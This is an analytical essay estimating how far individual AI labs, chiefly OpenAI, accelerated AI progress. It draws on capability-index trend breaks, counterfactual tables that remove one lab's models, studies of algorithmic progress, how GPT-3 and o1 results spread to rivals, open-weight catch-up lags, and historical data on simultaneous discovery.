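| Four models, February to June 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |
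| Ten non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | April 2025 | 8 months |

The top two rows differ by one model, GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and for almost a year no model beat it by much, so a trend line that starts there is nearly flat and makes the next breakthrough look enormous. The bottom row uses Epoch AI's own line for non-reasoning models. Nobody could have drawn that line in September 2024, because half of its models came out later, some from labs that had already seen o1.

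Even the date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier fit by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview appeared. The table gives some support to that date, because the best non-reasoning models improved by about 11 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, not far below the 14 points a year of the reasoning era. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had the best non-reasoning model at some point during that year. A September break would make OpenAI the obvious lab to credit, but if the break came in April, o1 can't have caused it and there are at least three labs to credit.

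Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines described these three best, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. But several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and in a smooth curve progress speeds up gradually, with no break to attribute to anyone.

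The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML in which models get five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs have concentrated their training. The 2024 acceleration may therefore be narrower than a general capability score implies. Epoch AI also points out that, within the same few months, labs used more reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers), their models began to write out their reasoning, and they used more computing power on each answer. The same acceleration could have appeared even if OpenAI did not originate all three changes.

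A change in slope is also hard to convert into months. On Epoch AI's trend lines, the best reasoning model of June 2026 was about 34 months ahead of where non-reasoning models would have been, and the lead grows every month. Crediting OpenAI with the whole lead assumes that no other lab would ever have built a reasoning model. If another lab would have started the same steeper trend six months later, OpenAI's contribution is six months at every later capability level, however far the new trend moves from the old one. Estimating that delay requires evidence about what other labs were working on, which the trend lines don't provide.

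### Whose trend it was

The frontier can accelerate because a single lab does. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts begun that year and still active, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this happened when OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and took over the frontier. In this account, Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, after which they caught up.

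Epoch AI's scores broadly fit this account. OpenAI gained about 2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then jumped by more than 7 points with o1-mini and gained about 16 points a year until April 2026. Anthropic gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, with no obvious break when o1 appeared. It then gained about 22 points a year until June 2026.

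If nostalgebraist is right, much of OpenAI's apparent acceleration in 2024 was the end of a slow period. Anthropic's later break from its trend might be the same speedup from reasoning models, arriving a year later, though others attribute it to coding agents beginning to help with research. The frontier has not sped up twice, as it should have if each lab had separately accelerated the field.

A single lab's trend rests on few models, so it is sensitive to which ones are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, in several ways. Without the smaller Sonnet models, the data matched a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A handful of points can't reliably show whether progress jumped because a lab built a bigger model or whether the rate of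 research increased lastingly, and the two have very different implications for the years ahead.

### Removing OpenAI from the table

A more direct way to estimate one lab's effect is to remove its models from the data and see when someone else first reached each score. The table below does this for OpenAI, using the scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

| ECI level | First model to reach it | First without OpenAI | Delay |
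|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 352 days |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | the same | 0 days |
| 135 | o1-mini, September 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 90 days |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 69 days |
| 145 | o3, April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 50 days |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 103 days |
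| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 126 days |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 47 days |

The median delay is about 80 days. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year stands out, and OpenAI has not had another like it since.

Small errors in the scores can change the individual delays substantially. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 154.98. Another 0.02 points would have cut the delay at level 155 from 126 days to 56, and the 90% interval for its score is more than three points wide. At 14 points a year, an error of two points corresponds to 52 days, about as long as some of the delays in the table. The delays also depend on which levels are chosen. The delay is 352 days at level 125 but 35 days at level 127, because GPT-4 scored only 126.2 and the models that passed 127 came out close together in spring 2024.

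Deleting only Google's models changes none of the eight dates, because Google was never first to any of these levels. Deleting both Google's and OpenAI's models delays level 150 by 182 days, compared with 103 days when only OpenAI's are deleted. Google was a substitute for OpenAI at that level, so its contribution shows up only when OpenAI's models are also deleted.

Two biases would also remain even if the scores improved. One is that the rivals in the third column had learned from OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which takes over at level 140, is a reasoning model that Anthropic released five months after o1-preview. Anthropic might have needed longer if OpenAI had never shown that such models work, so the 69-day estimate is too low. Under the extreme assumption that nobody else ever built a reasoning model and the field stayed on Epoch AI's non-reasoning line, level 140 would have come about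 11 months late and level 150 about 22 months late. That assumption is hard to believe because reasoning models soon spread to several labs, but the true figure could still be well above 69 days.

The other bias makes the estimated delays too long. OpenAI employed many of the field's best researchers and used a large share of its chips. Without OpenAI, rivals would have had some of those people and chips, and would probably have reached each level sooner than they did. Anthropic, which supplies the replacement at four of the seven delayed levels, was founded by people who had left OpenAI and who would presumably have been working somewhere else if OpenAI had not existed.

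The table therefore excludes OpenAI's models but assumes that OpenAI still hires the same people, buys the same chips and teaches its rivals the same lessons. Because the biases are in opposite directions, the 80 days are neither an upper nor a lower limit on OpenAI's net acceleration, although they measure its lead over the next lab quite well.

### Discoveries whose value grows with computing power

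In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of past gains in algorithms. Their findings differ from what a straight trend line suggests, which is that progress comes in many small steps, with each lab contributing its share. An earlier analysis of published models had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a model could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computation.

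Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold improvement. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the change of architecture described below, gives a total improvement of 21.7 times, but the combined improvement was only 7.9 times because the changes' effects partly overlapped. Anyone who credits labs by combining the gains reported in their papers will overcount in the same way.

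The gains were much larger for two changes whose value depends on the amount of computing power. One was the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other was a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. OpenAI researchers published such a rule in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.

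Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at the computing power of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain and the corrected rule a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they could account for, with shares calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 may come from better data, other innovations they did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

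The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models of 2023 had many billions. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key difference between the designs by 25% in either direction. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers.

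If the finding holds, it complicates the crediting of any discovery. The transformer's gain was about a factor of 77 at the computing power of 2017, and it grew as labs bought more chips. Neither the inventors nor the labs that bought the chips can claim all of the later gain, because it would not exist without the spending, and the same chips would have achieved far less with LSTMs. The case is like that of two labs that are each necessary, where removing either one loses the whole benefit. The finding also affects how to interpret GPT-3, because a lab that buys a large amount of computing power earlier also brings forward some algorithmic gains, and an analyst who counts the two separately will count part of the effect twice.

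Chinchilla raises a different difficulty. It was valuable partly because it corrected a mistaken rule that OpenAI had published, so any speedup from DeepMind's correction came from ending a slowdown that OpenAI's mistake had caused. A count of useful papers would credit both labs. The size of either effect is unclear because many labs have not disclosed which rule they followed.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, an efficiency technique. These models gain about 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so they show no yearly gain over them. A lab that only scales up a known design would therefore appear to make steady algorithmic progress when compared with LSTMs.

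A lack of computing power would rarely have stopped other groups from making the same discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with hardware no more powerful than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The team that invented the transformer trained all its models on a single machine with eight chips of an older type. Judged by computing power alone, dozens of groups could have done the same work.

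Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and they cover only what open developers chose to cite. Five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, partly because developers tend to cite their own work. The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest caution, because an idea whose value grows with scale looks unremarkable in a small experiment. A university group might have invented the transformer, seen a modest improvement and moved on, leaving the field to wait for someone with enough chips to notice what it could do. Replaceability therefore depends on whether others could have both made a discovery and recognised its value.

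### A trend break inside one lab

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that outsiders almost never see, the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is measured before the final stages of training, and is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. All 13 models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

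Taken at face value, six months at the new rate bring as much improvement as three and a half years at the old one. If progress would otherwise have continued at about the old rate, OpenAI has advanced its own pretraining by years.

But the old rate may be a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI did try a larger model in that period, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found it disappointing and that it added to doubts inside AI companies about making models bigger. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing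 power in quick succession. If so, the break in the trend comes from one company using up its backlog, and the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up with where it would have been without the failures.

AI agents might also have begun to speed up OpenAI's research, but the timing counts against this as the main cause of a break in February. OpenAI (2026) reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, and that before June the agents' total running time was below the human staff's total working time. Heavy use by a few key people could still have mattered, and agents may well have contributed to the models released later in the year.

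Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact. He also reports a separate worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the break, and a token change introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 seems unlikely to have caused a shift in 2026.

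OpenAI's curve alone doesn't show whether the field sped up. If Google and Anthropic kept improving their pretraining while OpenAI was stuck, then OpenAI's recovery moved the frontier much less than its own curve suggests. Checking this requires the same data from other labs. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also shows loss falling over time. Loss levels are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens, but the dates when each curve bends are easier to compare.

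Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage of training behind reasoning models. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. An analyst with only OpenAI's loss data would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. Up to mid-August, six months after the break in OpenAI's loss, the Epoch AI table shows no matching break in the ECI frontier. The best score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, about two points below the existing trend line and well within its margin of error. The table does not include the models OpenAI released in the autumn, so a delayed effect may still appear. For now, OpenAI has a break in 2024 on the ECI and one in 2026 on loss, so an estimate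 of how far it moved the field depends on which measure the analyst uses.

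## How fast results spread from one developer to others

After estimating that GPT-3 came ahead of the trend, Cottier looked at what other developers did next. His case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, date from 2022, and the field has changed a great deal since. They are still useful because he asked researchers who had worked on such models what had happened, and tried to quantify the effect of each thing a lab can release.

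### How long others took to match GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta released OPT-175B, an open model as good as GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3 was published, but researchers had to apply for permission to download its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The seven months run from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. If GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, as Cottier guessed, DeepMind was 14 months behind in what it could build. DeepMind then waited a year before publishing Gopher, so comparing publication dates gives a lag of 19 months. Seven months is the best measure of how fast DeepMind reacted, since it could hardly react to GPT-3 before hearing of it.

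A long lag can simply mean that a lab saw no reason to hurry. Meta published its model 23 months after GPT-3 appeared, but the project took only 78 days, 33 of them for training. Training ended about four months before publication, so the project probably started around 17 months after GPT-3. Waiting made the job cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

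EleutherAI, a research collective whose members mostly worked part-time, hurried to match GPT-3 but couldn't get enough chips. It started in December 2020, and by February 2022 its model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably models improve as they grow. Other developers, in Cottier's view, mainly lacked computing power and, after that, engineering skill.

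### The effect of knowing about GPT-3

Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at both Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from his estimate that GPT-3 was 11 months early, lowered it after hearing from researchers, and widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what the two labs had been planning.

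Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind had already begun scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Turc thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale. Turc also thought Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI, but didn't know whether Google would have made it a priority.

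Irving's remark shows that DeepMind did not start because of GPT-3, but not how much GPT-3 sped up the work. The six-month estimate therefore rests on a few conversations and a trend comparison that has its own problems. Cottier also uses six months to estimate how long another group would have taken to discover either a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had published neither. That looks too short for the model, because DeepMind needed seven months to finish Gopher even with GPT-3 as an example.

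It is also unclear which of OpenAI's actions sped up its rivals. For about six weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They jumped in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to the model began posting examples of it writing working code. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of this excitement from the effects of the paper and of inside knowledge. If most of the effect came from the excitement, OpenAI would have sped up its rivals nearly as much by offering the product without the paper.

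### Demonstration, method, code or weights

A lab can show that something works, describe its method, publish the code, or release the trained model. Cottier estimated how much time several of these disclosures saved other developers, or would have saved if the lab had made them.

| What other developers learn or receive | Who benefits | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
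| GPT-3's training settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (never released) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (never released) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A ready-made dataset and the code to prepare it (not available) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model of 2022 | People adapting models to particular tasks | 2 weeks | 0 to 2 months |

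Training settings, or *hyperparameters*, include how strongly a model adjusts after each batch of text. Developers normally find good values through trial runs. Cottier estimates that published settings saved 8% of the computing power needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, with an interval of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI copied many of OpenAI's settings because it couldn't afford its own search.

The demonstration had the largest effect on the labs closest to the frontier, which could already do everything else. Code mattered more to EleutherAI, which was short of experienced engineers, than to Meta, which had plenty. The demonstration therefore probably has the most influence on when the field reaches a new level of capability. Code and weights do more to increase the number of developers who can reach that level.

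OpenAI's paper described the method along with the results, so the six months cover the spread of both. AlphaFold 2 separates the two better. The academics who built a rival system, RoseTTAFold, knew only the outline of DeepMind's design, because DeepMind published its full method on the same day that they published theirs. With that outline and DeepMind's demonstration, they built a system that scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%, according to Epoch AI.

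The low figure for weights also comes from an unusual situation. OPT-175B and BLOOM appeared two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had better models and little to learn from these two. Cottier doubts that an earlier release would have helped developers much in training new models, since they would still have needed chips and skilled people.

Cottier describes a *diffusion cascade*, in which tools, datasets, smaller models and published details spread first and together make it easier to reproduce a model that its developer keeps closed. OpenAI never released its software for training GPT-3 across many chips, but Nvidia published a tool called Megatron-LM, which built heavily on OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the developers of BLOOM all used it. Cottier rated such tools as the strongest driver of the cascade, followed by the details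 that accumulate across many research papers.

It is hard to credit any one lab when developers build on results from several others. Meta trained OPT-175B with OpenAI's published method, Nvidia's tools and part of EleutherAI's dataset. Meta might have lost only a few weeks if one of these had been unavailable, but it would have lost far more time if all three had been.

### Catch-up lags since then

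Open developers have moved much closer to the frontier since OPT-175B. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, describes Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023) as the first open model to approach the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months up to October 2025. Between January and late May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points on the ECI.

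To get these figures, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It repeats the comparison on many resampled versions of the benchmark data, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. Under this generous standard, the average lag for 2026 is four months. It rises to six months if the open model must simply have the higher score, and that two-month difference is larger than the change in the lag since 2025.

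Other analysts have used different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the time horizons that METR measures. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks with those on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

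Hacking ability has drawn particular attention because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of this lag in 2026, and The Decoder reports the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity.

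| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Time horizon | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
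| The Decoder, on AISI's tests | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Frontier scores | 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

The most important difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so some of the apparent catching up on public benchmarks may come from that tuning. The measured lags also cover only released models, so they understate the lead of a closed lab that holds back its best model.

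Leads among the closed labs are shorter still. GPT-4 led for nearly a year. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and half of them held first place for about seven weeks or less. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days. Some of the changes in first place reflect score differences too small to be meaningful, and in others a lab's new model passed its own earlier one. For example, OpenAI's o1 ended the 96-day lead of o1-mini, so OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months.

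Seven weeks is too short for most rivals to have built their models in response. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run, and a lab must also design and test the model. When a new leader appears, the model that will replace it is usually already in training. Its developers might change the final stages of training after seeing that release, but they would probably have had a strong model anyway.

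### The copying of o1

OpenAI's o1 seems to be a clearer case of one lab's work guiding others. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

The lag is much longer when measured from OpenAI's internal work. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, date an early form of o1, called Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. That was ten months before OpenAI released o1-preview and 14 months before R1. No rival released a comparable model in those ten months, but several did within months of seeing OpenAI's. We would expect this if OpenAI's demonstration led rivals to build their own.

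Buck and Anders have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the technique. If so, OpenAI underestimated its lead, which is a reason to be cautious when a lab's staff argue that rivals would have done the same work anyway.

Some evidence suggests, however, that results can spread within weeks. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Either the technique is easy once a lab knows that it works, or Anthropic already had most of the pieces. If the rumour is true, release dates can be a misleading measure of how fast results spread, because Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until five months after o1-preview.

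### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can also catch up through *distillation*, which now means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. The term originally meant training a small model on the full set of probabilities that a larger model assigns to possible outputs.

Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models to reason. Anthropic accused MiniMax of having at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks might amount to 100 billion tokens. How much a student model learns depends on its size. On competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 80%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

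A distilled model may do well on the tests its developer cares about and worse elsewhere, and distillation doesn't replace a lab's own reinforcement learning. Distillation also makes a short lag weaker evidence that knowledge has spread. Buck and Anders point out that open-weight developers have probably used it heavily, so the gap in capability understates how far behind their algorithms are. A follower that depends on a leader's answers will have trouble overtaking the leader, so distillation does much more to make existing capabilities cheap or free to download sooner than to advance the frontier.

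In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that copying and distillation probably couldn't make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. A more efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the lab with less computing power more than its rival, and published ideas help both. Even a lab that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't freed them from paying for research.

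Distillation helps trailing developers catch up, but Epoch AI doubts that a several-fold saving is enough to close a tenfold gap. It accepts that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that conclusion.

As a rough calculation, suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, which grows about 12-fold a year from computing power and algorithms combined. A lab with the same algorithms as the leader and a tenth of its computing power would then be ln 10 / ln 12 years behind, or about 11 months. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is close to that. The lag of four months on the ECI is much shorter, and distillation and tuning for public tests could both contribute to the difference. On either measure, the followers seem to have algorithms nearly as good as the leaders', or something that makes up for worse ones. They could have got these algorithms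 from the leaders, the public literature or their own research, and the calculation doesn't show which.

### What labs keep to themselves

AI developers used to share their work openly. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* describes a field in which researchers were expected to put their code online promptly, and could ask for a citation when they published an idea at a conference but couldn't stop anyone from using it. Even the leading labs still published most of their training settings in the GPT-3 era. Cottier thought this helped them attract researchers, who like others to be able to check and admire their work.

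The labs had already begun to delay publication, though. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner than it did, and that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner. Both labs seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and he thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. A lab that waits risks a rival publishing first, and Cottier found some evidence that people at OpenAI worried about this.

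He predicted in 2022, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers would become more closed. Buck and Anders say that outsiders today know little about how companies train a model's character, and less than the two of them would like about how companies train reasoning models. Open-weight developers also withhold information. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

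Secrets still leak out of AI companies. Buck guesses that working inside a frontier company would be about as useful to him as getting all his information about AI 2.5 months earlier, and the median answer from company staff he asked was similar. He has many friends at the labs and hears a lot of gossip, so insiders presumably have a larger advantage over ordinary outsiders. His guess is also about information that helps make AI safe, and Buck and Anders think secret algorithms matter least for that purpose. It is therefore weak evidence about how long a lab can keep a technical method from its competitors.

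The gap also changes with competition. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could hold back a leading model for so long under today's competition. They expect secrecy to increase again if one company pulls far enough ahead that it no longer needs to hurry its releases.

Stopping leaks altogether would be expensive. A method is harder to protect than a model's weights, which are a file that a company can restrict access to. A method exists in code, messages, experiments and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass it on (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, lists 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain such knowledge and describes five levels of protection.

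The main defence at every security level is to limit what each person knows to what their job requires. The lower levels extend ordinary company security. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. A lab that adopted such measures would leak less to its rivals, but would probably also do its own research more slowly. If it kept releasing products, rivals could still see what was possible, which is what Google and DeepMind most needed to learn from GPT-3.

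### Reading a short lag

A leading lab can make a large difference even when the next lab follows soon after, though people often take a short lag as a sign that it made little. Suppose lab A reaches a milestone in January and lab B reaches it four months later, in May. If B learned nothing from A, the milestone would still have come in May without A. But if A's example saved B ten months of work, then without A, B would have reached the milestone the following March, 14 months after A did.

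If B would have been the next lab to reach the result, the delay without A is the observed lag plus any time A saved B. The lag is therefore the minimum delay, unless A slowed B down in other ways, for example by hiring people who would otherwise have worked at B. For GPT-3 and Gopher, the lag was seven months and Cottier's estimate of the time saved is six, which gives a delay of 13 months. His interval of 1 to 18 months gives a range of 8 to 25. This applies only to the first milestone. Later ones would be delayed less, as in the model of a single discovery.

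An estimator has to find out how much of the follower's speed came from the leader. The most direct evidence is when the follower started. DeepMind was scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, which is evidence against giving OpenAI full credit for Gopher. Meta began OPT-175B long after GPT-3 appeared and explicitly set out to replicate it, so the project depended on OpenAI's example.

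Periods of secrecy are also informative. If a rival matches a result while its inventor is still keeping it secret, the rival either found it independently or learned it through a leak. Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the scaling rule behind Chinchilla before DeepMind published it. Unless the rule had leaked, the leading labs would have had it without DeepMind's work, and publishing it mainly helped everyone else. By contrast, nobody matched o1 for ten months, which suggests that other leading labs would not have had reasoning models as soon without OpenAI's work.

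A follower's design can show where its ideas came from. EleutherAI reused OpenAI's settings, while Moonshot was already using its own version of sparse attention when DeepSeek published a similar one. To detect distillation, analysts look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often and check whether other models overuse them too. Some of these comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's, though Epoch AI is unsure how strong such evidence is.

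Comparing how quickly rivals match published and withheld results would also help. If they match published results much sooner, publication probably speeds them up. The comparison is only fair if both groups of results are equally hard to reproduce, but labs have the most reason to withhold the results that rivals would find hardest to reproduce. A better test would use results that became public, or stayed secret, for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

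## Natural experiments from the history of science and industry

Economists who study research look for events that removed a contributor or opened up someone's results for reasons unrelated to the research's progress, such as a scientist's sudden death or a lawsuit that forced a company to share its patents. They call such an event a *natural experiment* because it does by accident roughly what an experimenter would do on purpose.

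The cause of the event matters because labs rarely close at random. If an AI lab shuts down and its speciality then stagnates, the closure may have caused the stagnation. Or investors may have closed the lab because they saw that the speciality was running out of ideas. A researcher's fatal heart attack is much less likely to depend on the state of the field.

Even when an event is accidental, a before-and-after comparison can mislead, because output might have changed anyway. Economists use a method called *difference-in-differences* to account for this, subtracting the change in a similar group that didn't experience the event. Suppose a subfield published 100 papers a year before its leading scientist died and 90 a year afterwards, while similar subfields whose leaders survived went from 100 to 85. The first subfield fell by 10 papers and the others by 15, so the estimated effect of the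 death is five more papers a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the death, so researchers check whether they moved together beforehand. It also assumes that the death didn't affect the comparison group, and the equivalent assumption would be hard to satisfy for AI labs that read one another's papers.

### Simultaneous discovery

When several people make the same discovery independently, we can see who would have made it without the first discoverer. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had assembled 264 cases, according to the economist Carolyn Stein. Merton argued that simultaneous discovery was the rule and that a discovery with only one discoverer needed explaining. As the historian John Hedley Brooke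 describes the argument, most single discoveries were cases in which the first person to finish had forestalled the others. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant inventions show that two or more teams produced almost all of them at nearly the same time.

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's can't show how common simultaneous discovery is, because they leave out every discovery that nobody else was close to making. Their 150 cases could come from 200 discoveries or from two million. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* partly avoids this problem because its sample includes inventions with a single inventor. Potter started with about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, checked each one for other inventors, and found that multiple invention was very common. However, his sample contains only inventions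 that became famous.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to count cases in fuller records, most of whose entries are not famous at all.

| Record | What counts as a simultaneous discovery | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966 | Someone else publishes first during a project | about 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish before either result is public | 2.9% of proteins |
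| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
| US patent disputes, 1998–2014 | The patent office has to decide who invented first | 0.02% of applications |

Some of these figures are rough. Only 1.2% of the scientists in the survey said someone had already beaten them to their current project, and Clancy doubled this, assuming the average project was half finished. The figure for technical terms is probably too high, because an author who used a new term in two papers could count twice.

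If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else comes up with an abandoned idea and publishes it, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance is clear only in hindsight, because few people are looking for them.

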